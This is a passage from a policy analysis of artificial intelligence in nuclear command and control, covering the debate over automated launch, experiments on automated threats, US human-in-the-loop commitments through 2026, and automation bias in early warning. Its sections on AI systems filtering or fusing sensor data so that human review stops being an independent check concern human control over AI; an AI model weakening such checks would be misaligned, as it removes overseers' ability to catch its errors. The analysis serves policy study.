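North's best choice now depends on what it expects South to do. If South keeps people in charge, North does the same, because it prefers 4 to 3. If South automates, North automates too, because it prefers 2 to 0. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, since each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

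The scores also show how sure North has to be. Let *p* be the probability, in North's judgment, that South keeps people in charge. Then North expects

- 4*p* from keeping people in charge, and
- 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from automating.

Keeping people in charge is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than two-thirds. If North puts the probability at 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from automating, so it automates. If a promise from South raises the probability to 75 percent, the figures become 3 and 2.75, and North keeps people in charge. The promise changes North's decision even though North still thinks there is a one in four chance that South is lying.

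The commissioners' reasoning fits an assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma they named. They described automated launch systems as dangerous to build, and they expected a country's choice to depend on its confidence in its rival. Both points fit an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma that confidence would not change the country's choice.

Even in the assurance game, it's hard to see why North should believe South's promise to keep people in charge. If South has secretly automated, it scores 3 when North keeps people in charge and only 2 when North automates. So a dishonest South wants North to trust it, and would make the same promise as an honest one. North can learn something from the promise only if South would lose something by breaking it.

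The threat of condemnation could supply that penalty if there were a good chance of exposure. Suppose a country loses 4 points if it is caught automating alone after promising not to, and the chance of getting caught is one in two. The expected loss is 2, which lowers the lone automator's score in the prisoner's dilemma from 5 to 3 and turns it into the assurance game. If the chance of getting caught is only one in ten, the score falls to 4.6, which is still more than 4, and the country automates. So the commissioners' argument still requires some verification, and spies, leaks and defectors would have to provide some of the evidence that inspectors otherwise would.

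Governments might also make automation less appealing by sharing what they know about its failures. A country can learn from this without trusting its rival's promises, because it can test its own systems for the same faults. The Commission's proposed talks with Russia and China might help in this way even if they produced no promise. The Commission also suggested that states agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would prevent software from escalating in certain situations, including to nuclear use, without a human decision. Outsiders would find these as hard to check as the promise.

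The commissioners thought a US statement would reduce rivals' fear of a surprise nuclear attack by an AI-enabled American system, whatever other states did. This seems right for an attack that a machine starts by mistake, but the statement would not rule out an equally deadly surprise attack ordered by a president. Luke O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019) described a persistent Russian fear that accurate US conventional weapons, combined with missile defenses, could give the United States an advantage in striking first. A promise about who authorizes nuclear weapons would do little to reduce that fear.

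### Leaders who trust machines more than people

In another endnote, the commissioners conceded that some leaders might instead automate because they trust machines more than humans to execute a launch order. A dictator who fears a coup, for instance, may doubt that his officers would obey. In the assurance game, suppose that not having to rely on officers who might disobey is worth 2 extra points to North's leader. Automating then gives him 5 or 4, depending on South's choice, while keeping people in charge gives him 4 or 0, so he automates whatever South does.

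The commissioners accepted that a political agreement would probably not help in such cases. They thought the offer would still be useful because it would draw attention to other countries' "irresponsible and dangerous behavior." So the recommendation had two purposes, to win a commitment from Russia and China and to embarrass them if they refused. These purposes can conflict. Officials who expect a condemnation campaign may treat the offer as a trap, and reassurance in the assurance game depends on each side believing the other means well.

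### The case for an automated American response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019), two US specialists in nuclear deterrence, had argued for something close to the opposite policy in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They began with the shrinking time a president has to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut this to half an hour or less. An engineer at RAND told them that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might take six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could be hard to detect and might destroy the command system before anyone gave an order. An enemy that expected this might be more willing to attack.

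Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the president could choose responses to different attacks ahead of time. An AI system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct US forces to carry it out. A defender of the plan could claim that it satisfies the handbook's requirement of presidential authorization, because the president would have approved the responses in advance. It would probably still break the Commission's rule, since the software would judge whether an attack was under way and how to answer it.

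The proposal was more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin also listed three other options:

- The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, and decide on a response afterward.
- It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent.
- It could put its own fast or hard-to-detect missiles close to its adversaries, so that they felt the same time pressure and agreed to arms control.

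They wrote that AI was "no panacea," that its failures were numerous, and that a system could not learn nuclear war through repeated play the way a program learns the board game Go. They expected AI to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree," and said they were concerned mainly with the time problem rather than any one solution.

The response was mostly hostile. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), the writer summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, made a more detailed reply and disputed that warning times had shrunk much:

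- Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle, the Avangard, is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance. It makes the target harder to predict, but it gives the president more time.
- Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, the Poseidon, threatens ports and coastal cities. It could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska.
- Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades.

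O'Brien's second objection was that an automated system would be least reliable in a crisis or war, when it would be needed most. Before a crisis, an adversary has good reason to feed false data to US sensors. During a war, it may destroy the sensors and the networks that carry their data. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, but a nuclear warning system would have to interpret missing and misleading reports. A system cautious enough to ignore ambiguous signs of attack might also wait too long to solve the problem that Lowther and McGiffin wanted it to solve.

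O'Brien is persuasive about the glide vehicle and the torpedo. His point about cruise missiles is weaker, since an old danger can still justify a new defense. But he also suggested other ways to make sure that somebody can give the order, none of which would let a false alarm launch a missile automatically. They include mobile command posts, backup communications, a presidential plane that can refuel in the air, and a "letter of last resort" that tells submarine captains what to do if their government no longer exists.

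Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He argued that skeptics expect AI to be perfect, although humans make mistakes because of stress, bias and groupthink. He thought layers of protection, which had kept human errors from causing a nuclear war, could do the same for AI errors. He also expected Russia and China to adopt the technology without moral qualms and force the United States to follow. In March 2024, War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had carried the debate, published a second article by Lowther and McGiffin, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

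Lowther is right that people make mistakes, but they have also corrected machines. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported an American attack that was not happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz add that people tend to trust computers too much, so a future officer in Petrov's position might believe the warning. There is also very little data on nuclear war for training an AI system. Lowther's layers of protection would have to include a person with the time and confidence to overrule the software, but he and McGiffin thought the president lacked the time.

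Lowther and McGiffin's argument also exposes a limit in the Commission's. The commissioners assumed that a country would automate mainly because it feared its rivals were doing so. Lowther and McGiffin feared fast, stealthy missiles, which would be just as fast if a person ordered the launch. A Russian promise to keep people in charge would therefore not reassure them, though limits on the missiles might.

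### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive reason to automate. Horowitz had advised the Commission, but this research came after its report. Many scholars doubt that a country can use nuclear threats to take territory from another nuclear power, because carrying out the threat would invite the country's own destruction, so the target can assume it is bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz compare such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing a nuclear launch to a computer might work the same way, because the computer would not take retaliation into account unless someone programmed it to.

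They tested this idea with an imaginary crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, the decision to launch remains with Putin, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

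The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how strongly they would support Britain helping to cross it. They also estimated the risk of an accidental Russian launch. In the two public samples, separate groups each read one version of the explicit threat. The members of Parliament (MPs) each read both versions, in random order, because there were so few of them.

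| Sample | Chance of Russian nuclear use | Willingness to cross Russia's line | Risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 UK MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

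In the first sample, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. But between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it, so even a more effective threat left NATO with considerable public support. The researchers made the test harder for the second sample by removing a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but it no longer made people significantly more willing to back down.

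The results for the MPs are the most relevant to government decisions and the hardest to interpret. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that on average they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 39.1 percent for the automated threat and 38.5 percent for the threat that left the decision to Putin. But they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. If automation made no difference, a gap in willingness of that size would appear by chance about 2 percent of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine because nobody can bargain with it. The MPs may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from such an unusual threat.

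The earlier version also included a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to intervene but did not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent. Making the threat explicit raised that estimate by about four points, and automating it added only about another half a point. A leader who wanted British politicians to take a threat seriously could therefore get most of the effect by making it explicit, without building an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz also conclude that the MPs' answers suggest somewhat limited incentives to automate.

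The experiment also leaves out how hard it would be for a real government to prove that its weapons are automated. The participants learned from intelligence agencies that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to prove it, and NATO governments might suspect a hidden off switch. A government trying to frighten others would have almost as much trouble proving that it has automated its weapons as one trying to reassure them would have proving that it hasn't. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that even an uncertain claim could have some effect, but they did not test this.

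In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* distinguished between defensive and offensive uses of automated nuclear launch systems. The Soviet system was defensive, since it was supposed to guarantee retaliation after an American attack. Russia could use a new system offensively, to scare off a NATO country's allies while it seized part of that country. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, which they call extremely dangerous.

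The Commission's argument does not address the use of automation to coerce rivals. If automation helps with coercion, a country gains more by automating alone, and the assurance game can turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Judging by the MPs' answers, the increase may be small. It may be larger for a government that mainly wants to frighten the public, since ordinary citizens in both samples found the automated threat clearly more believable.

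A promise of human control would be easier to check against automation used as a threat, because a threat works only if the target knows about it. A government can hide a system that it builds out of fear, but a leader who had promised to keep people in charge would have to break that promise in public to make the threat, so no inspector would be needed to detect it. However, a government that wanted to keep the option could refuse to promise. When Schwartz and Horowitz published their study in January 2026, the United States, China, Britain and France had all made some public commitment to human control, and Russia had not.

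## Did the United States adopt the rule on human authorization?

In October 2022, the Pentagon promised that people would take part in every critical step of a nuclear launch decision. The promise appeared in the Nuclear Posture Review, as the Commission had wanted, and the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026. Neither statement used the Commission's wording. The promise covers more of the launch process than the Commission had asked for, but it doesn't mention AI. Congress put a weaker version into law in 2024 and began debating an outright ban in 2026.

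### Two promises in 2022

The first promise came jointly from France, Britain and the United States. On July 29, 2022, nearly 17 months after the Commission's final report, they submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). This treaty recognizes five countries as nuclear powers, and its other members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The paper lists nine measures for reducing nuclear risk, which the three governments offered for the whole conference to endorse. In the seventh, they promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In another, they promised procedures that give leaders enough time to think in a crisis. They mentioned neither AI nor the Commission, and they described human control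 as "long-standing policy."

The Pentagon published its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* on October 27, 2022. It was the first since 2018 (Congressional Research Service, 2022), so it was the "next" review the Commission had referred to. In it, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons (U.S. Department of Defense, 2022).

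The promise to keep a human in the loop concludes an argument about accidental nuclear war. The Pentagon wrote that US land-based missiles are on daily alert but not on a "hair trigger," that several layers of safeguards prevent a mistaken or unauthorized launch, and that different kinds of sensors would confirm an attack. It also said that US forces could survive a first strike and did not depend on launching before enemy warheads landed. It expected the president to have time for full deliberation "in the most plausible scenarios." Those scenarios presumably exclude a massive surprise attack, which would leave the president less than 15 minutes. But the promise covers "all cases," including this one, in which Lowther and McGiffin thought a person might be too slow.

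"Informing" and "executing" refer to the steps before and after the president's decision. The crews who judge whether a satellite has detected a real attack and the officer who briefs the president inform the decision. The staff who encode the order and the crews who turn their keys execute it. The Commission's rule covers only the authorization itself. The Pentagon apparently took that step for granted, since US policy already reserved it for the president, and added a promise about the steps before and after it.

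On paper, the Pentagon promised more than the Commission asked for. The commissioners wanted AI to help with early warning and said nothing about whether people had to check its conclusions. The Pentagon's promise also permits AI in early warning, but only if a person takes part in every critical action. The review does not define "critical," so officials can decide which actions count.

### A clause that disappeared

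In February 2023, the State Department published a political declaration on the military use of AI, a set of nonbinding principles that it hoped other governments would endorse. *Should algorithms control nuclear weapons launch codes*, a news article from the time, reported that the declaration reserved decisions about nuclear use for humans. The nuclear clause used the three-power paper's wording about informing and executing decisions, and because the declaration was about AI, it connected the rule to AI directly, as the Commission had wanted. But the State Department removed the clause from the revised declaration it released in November 2023.

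The reason is unclear, but the choice may have had more to do with winning signatures than with nuclear policy. Most of the governments that the State Department hoped to sign up have no nuclear weapons and so had nothing to promise. Some of them support a complete ban on nuclear weapons and may have disliked a text that treated nuclear use as a legitimate decision for anyone. The department may also have thought the clause unnecessary, because the United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022.

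The United States continued to support the rule. In 2024 it endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a nonbinding text from an international summit on military AI in South Korea, which has almost the same nuclear wording as the three-power paper of 2022. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, treats the paper, the declaration and the blueprint as parts of one effort centered on keeping a human in the loop. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

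### Congress and the White House, 2023 to 2024

A later president could withdraw any of these promises without anyone's approval. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. It would have prohibited the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system that lacked "meaningful human control." According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, the bill would have written the promise in the Nuclear Posture Review into law. Congress did not pass it.

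In October 2024, the White House published a framework for AI in national security that prohibited agencies, among other uses, from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. This turned the Pentagon's sentence from 2022 into an instruction to agencies about AI. But the framework followed from an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He then ordered a review of the policies made under the revoked order, and it is unclear whether agencies still have to follow the framework.

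Congress passed a short provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. Section 1638 makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions." *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Washington advocacy group the Arms Control Association, quotes the main sentence. A positive action is presumably one that a person has to take, such as turning a key, so merely having a chance to object would not be enough.

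This provision explicitly mentions AI, and only Congress can repeal it. But it is a statement of policy that uses "should" instead of "shall," and the quoted sentence includes no penalty. It also covers only the steps after the president's decision, so an AI system that gave the president a false warning of attack would not obviously violate it, as long as people still carried out the resulting order.

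### The position in late 2026

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review has not been replaced. Liang's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (2026) reported that Assistant Secretary of Defense Robert Kadlec told a House subcommittee on March 17, 2026, that the Pentagon was conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the Pentagon had no plans for a new posture review. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) still described the 2022 review as the last formal one. No rule makes an old review expire, but a new administration doesn't have to follow it.

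The strategy review concerns which nuclear weapons the United States needs and how it might use them. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, is leading it with Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of Strategic Command. In August 2026, they previewed more options for limited nuclear strikes. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) quoted Colby calling part of the work a "relook at the employment guidance," which he connected with the commander's responsibilities and the defense secretary's authorities. In September, Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) described the review as ongoing.

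According to the Arms Control Association (2026), Colby and Correll both emphasized that the United States was not changing its public policy on when it would use nuclear weapons. We can infer little from this about human authorization, which concerns who decides to use them. The Pentagon must send Congress a report before new employment guidance takes effect, but the association warned that any public description might reveal little. So outsiders might not learn from the review if officials wanted to give software a larger role in nuclear operations.

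The clearest evidence of current policy is a national report that the Trump administration published in May 2026 for the next NPT conference. In it, the administration promised that the United States would always keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The wording is almost the same as the Biden administration's but omits "all actions critical to." Without those words, the promise could require a person to take part either somewhere in each stage or in every part of it. The United States also told the conference that it had held a voluntary event there to discuss the report. Russia and China belong to the treaty, so the administration made its promise to the two governments the Commission most wanted to reassure.

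Strategic Command has taken a similar position. General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet, last reviewed in July 2026, lists the main US commitments in chronological order. It lists nothing between the 2024 texts and the May 2026 report. This gap suggests that the fiscal 2026 defense act added nothing important on human authorization.

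The bills for fiscal 2027 go much further. By June 2026, several senators had proposed limits on military AI, and most of their bills included a nuclear rule:

- The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon."
- A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also prohibit the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).
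- The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would prohibit the secretary of defense from using AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon."

The Senate Armed Services Committee put language close to the Coons-Reed bill into its draft of the annual defense act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text. The committee's version covers a decision to launch *or detonate* a nuclear weapon, a useful addition because a bomb dropped from an aircraft is not obviously "launched." It does not include Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting.

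The committee did not intend to slow down military AI in general. Under the Coons-Reed bill, Pentagon policy is to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. The bill exempts mines, unguided munitions and several other categories from its reviews, but not from the nuclear prohibition. The prohibition applies "except as may be provided in another statute." Congress could pass an exception even without this clause, but the clause means that the Pentagon could not create one by itself.

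The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On July 14, a motion to limit debate on whether to take up the bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). That vote concerned the whole defense bill, so it is weak evidence of how much support the nuclear clause had. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to include strong limits in the final act. Congress had not finished the act by early December. The House and Senate must agree on one text, and negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber supports.

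### What the different wordings would forbid

| Text | Who must follow it | Steps it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, March 2021 | The United States, and other nuclear states if they agreed | Authorizing use | Recommendation |
| Three-power paper, July 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Informing and executing | Declaration, not withdrawn |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The US government | Informing and executing | Policy of the last administration; no newer review |
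| Political declaration, February 2023 | States that endorse it | Informing and executing | Declaration; clause gone since November 2023 |
| White House framework, October 2024 | Agencies using AI for national security | Informing and executing | Policy; current force unclear |
| Defense act for fiscal 2025, Section 1638 | The US government | Executing | Law, as a statement of policy |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | The US government | Informing and executing | Declaration by the current administration |
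| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, 2023 | Anyone spending federal money | Launching | Bill, not passed |
| Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 | The secretary of defense | Deciding to launch or detonate | Bill, not passed |

Three hypothetical cases show how much the choice of steps matters. In the first, software detects an attack and launches a response that the president approved months earlier, much as Lowther and McGiffin proposed. In the second, software recommends a strike and the president orders it. In the third, the president orders a strike and software sends the order directly to the missiles, with no crew turning a key. The table gives a plain reading of each text, which a government lawyer might dispute.

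| Text | Software responds with a preapproved strike | Software recommends, president orders | President orders, software launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nuclear Posture Review | Forbidden | Allowed if people take part in the critical steps | Forbidden |
| Fiscal 2025 act | Against US policy | Allowed | Against US policy |
| Senate committee's bill | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
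| Slotkin's bill | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

The first case shows the main weakness of rules about the "decision." Defenders of an automated system could say that the president had decided in advance, and the Commission's proposal and the Senate committee's bill are equally open to this argument. The Nuclear Posture Review is not, because it requires a person to take part in both judging the attack and launching the missiles, and the software would do both alone.

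The third case matters because launch crews are the last people who could notice that an order is invalid. The Commission's rule and the Senate committee's bill would both let software replace them. Slotkin's bill would prohibit this if the software counted as AI, although ordinary computers already handle parts of the process.

The Pentagon policy has the most protective wording, and it is also the easiest for a president to change. The Senate committee's ban would be harder to undo, but it is narrower. Congress could broaden the ban by adding the Pentagon's words "informing and executing." Sensors already inform the president automatically, though, so Congress would have to define which steps need a person.

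A law would also make the American promise more believable to other governments, because a president can drop a policy quietly, perhaps in a classified document. Breaking a statute would require officials to spend money or build systems illegally, and the congressional committees that oversee classified nuclear programs could find out. Russia and China still couldn't inspect American launch systems, but they would have more reason to expect a secret violation to leak.

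A recommendation's outcome can be *adopted* (done as asked), *partly adopted* (done in a weaker or narrower form), *attempted* (tried without result) or *not taken up* (no action found). The Commission's first two requests were for a clear public statement and for its repetition in the next Nuclear Posture Review. Both count as adopted, because the review's promise to keep people involved in all cases excludes an AI system that launches on its own, and the fiscal 2025 act names AI. A strict reader could still give a lower grade, because the review's sentence does not mention AI and the Commission had wanted the government to rule out AI explicitly. The requests to press Russia and China need a separate grade, since the United States could not fulfill them alone.

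### Did the Commission make the difference?

The Commission may have influenced the Pentagon, since it asked for a sentence in the next Nuclear Posture Review and one appeared there 19 months later. But the commissioners had described the rule as existing policy, and the three governments described it in nearly the same way in July 2022. An administration that already followed the rule had little reason not to state it, and might have done so without a request.

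The wording also gives little support to a direct link with the Commission. Officials drafting from its text would probably have written about who can "authorize" nuclear use and mentioned AI. Instead, the three-power paper and, three months later, the Pentagon's review both use the unusual phrase "informing and executing." The simplest explanation is that the same nuclear policy officials worked on both texts and were thinking about the whole launch process.

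People connected to the Commission could have carried the idea into government. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, held a senior White House job in technology and national security from March 2021 to mid-2022. Michael Horowitz, who had advised the Commission, joined the Pentagon in 2022 and worked on its policy for autonomous weapons. Both were well placed to promote the Commission's recommendation, but their positions do not show that either man wrote or suggested the sentence.

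The Commission's link to Congress is much clearer. When Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck announced their bill in 2023, they presented it as following through on the Commission's recommendation. The Arms Control Association describes the Senate committee's 2026 prohibition as a measure the four had sought three years earlier. The association's fact sheet also introduces the subject with the Commission's recommendation. Advocates and lawmakers evidently found it useful to cite an official body that strongly favored military AI.

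Even in Congress, the Commission was not the only reason lawmakers proposed the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the Senate limits to a more recent concern involving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The nuclear clause is one of three prohibitions in the Coons-Reed bill. The others restrict surveillance of people in the United States and lethal attacks by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Lawmakers who cared mainly about those issues may have added the nuclear rule because hardly anyone opposed it.

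The Pentagon would probably have promised human control without the Commission, because it had to give up almost nothing to do so and US allies were ready to make the same promise. The Commission contributed most clearly to the attempt to make the promise binding, which Congress has not completed.

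## Does a human decision amount to human control?

If a computer wrongly reported a nuclear attack and the president ordered a counterattack, the United States would have followed the Commission's rule that a person must authorize any nuclear launch. Yet the Commission also welcomed AI in early warning, and the president would depend on the results. A human decision gives people control only if they can check the software's conclusions against another source and have the time and nerve to overrule it. The Commission's rule doesn't guarantee either condition.

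In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, imagined the extreme case, in which a chain of software turns data from satellites and radars into a high-confidence recommendation to a national leader, with no people in between. The leader still decides, so there is technically a human in the loop. But the leader knows only what the software has supplied and has little basis for disagreeing.

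### How software could shape the decision

The computers that now process warning data mostly follow rules that programmers wrote. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 officials and experts, describes the United States as already using this older kind of AI to combine data for early warning. Machine learning would be a bigger change because even specialists often cannot explain why a model reached a particular answer.

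At the detection stage, AI could filter out false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. This would be useful because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. But a filter can also discard readings from a real missile, and operators may never see them.

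The next step is fusion, combining data from different sensors into one picture. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that could fuse satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports on space and missile threats in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on September 24, 2026. It wanted results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software also had to show its reasoning, give confidence scores and record where its data came from. Its alerts could go to an analyst or feed an automated process. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presented the project as a missile defense effort. The call does not single out nuclear warning, but it does show what the Pentagon wants from fusion.

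Fusion can weaken the independence of the satellites and radars, which is the main protection against a false alarm. Suppose a severe crisis lasted 1,000 days and a real attack came on one of them. The satellites would detect it, but would also raise a false alarm on about 10 other days. These numbers and those for the radars below are invented.

| What the officers see | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
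|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Satellite alarm, and radars that wrongly confirm 1 false alarm in 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Satellite alarm, and software that wrongly reads the radar data as confirmation in half of the false alarms | 1 | 5 | 17% |

In the last row, the software has used the satellite alarm to interpret faint or ambiguous radar signals, so the radar no longer provides a separate check. The officers would still see two sensors agree, as in the row above, and might feel just as sure. The same arithmetic applies to human review. An officer who looks at the original data can rule out many false alarms, but if the officer nearly always accepts the software's answer, the review rules out few, and the president still hears that a human has confirmed the attack.

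Once officers believe a missile is in the air, someone has to assess what it means. A launch could be a test, an accident or the start of a war, and Agahi points out that software may lack the political and military context to tell them apart. Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT and former Joint Staff official, suggested supplying some of that context by quickly adding intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness and patrols, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). This might help officers dismiss a stray launch when tensions are low. During a crisis, the adversary's forces would already be on alert, so the same data would make a false alarm look more convincing.

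Some of the AI that influences a nuclear assessment may be outside the nuclear system. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. He was especially worried about language models, because an analyst might use one for a routine summary that later feeds into a nuclear assessment with no label showing that AI was used.

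The last stage is the presentation of options. Long describes a series of small steps, starting from the binder of reference material that a president would use today:

1. An aide puts the same pages on a tablet.
2. The tablet links to other databases, so the president can look things up without asking an officer.
3. The software guesses what the president is trying to find out and offers it.
4. The software recommends a course of action and lists its pros and cons.

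Each step may be reasonable on its own, but Long thinks each probably adds risk. The Commission's rule would permit them all. Even the design of a screen can matter. The 2025 workshop report compares a green box reporting missile fueling with a flashing red box reporting launch preparations. Both could describe the same event, but the red box would probably put much more pressure on a president to act.

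### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when there is good reason to doubt it. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with a simulated flight task. Some participants monitored the instruments unaided, while others had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the people using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for people without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, many participants followed it even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

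The participants were students, and nobody's life depended on their choices. Warning crews train constantly and know that false alarms happen. But the same research group found similar errors among professional pilots, so training does not remove the problem. Presidents train much less than the crews. The workshop report adds that people lean more on technology when the stakes are high and time is short, and that they may lose the skills to work without it.

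Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine when it is right. An officer who has seen many false alarms might dismiss a real attack, which is one reason to want more accurate warning software. But greater accuracy can make automation bias worse, because few officers will be ready to challenge software that has been right 999 times in a row.

The US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify potential targets in its 2026 conventional war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. On February 28, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of what can happen when people act on assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them.

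### Two false alarms

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows how a person can catch a warning system's mistake. Satellites in Oko, a new system, reported one American missile launch and then four more, because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered their sensors. Stanislav Petrov did not know this and later admitted that he had never been certain the alarm was false. But he refused to believe it because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles when it had about a thousand. He also distrusted such a new system, and ground radars showed nothing.

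An AI that combined the data might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. It could easily have taken into account that the radars had detected nothing. It could have recognised that the number of missiles was suspiciously small if its designers had specified what a real attack would look like, though they would have been guessing. It would probably have struggled with the reflected sunlight, because a new system has few records of rare faults to learn from. Petrov could see that the warning made no sense without identifying the fault.

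The form of the AI's answer would also have mattered. Petrov could see that the satellites and the radars disagreed. If a display had combined their data into a single figure, such as an 80 percent chance of attack, he would not have seen the disagreement. The workshop report predicts that people will find it especially hard to do what Petrov did once AI is part of the warning system.

Lin prefers an American example from November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer, which then showed a large Soviet attack. Someone had to look beyond the data on the screen to recognize the false alarm, because a good training tape imitates all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin therefore thinks that an AI integrating those data would "almost certainly" have concluded that the attack was real.

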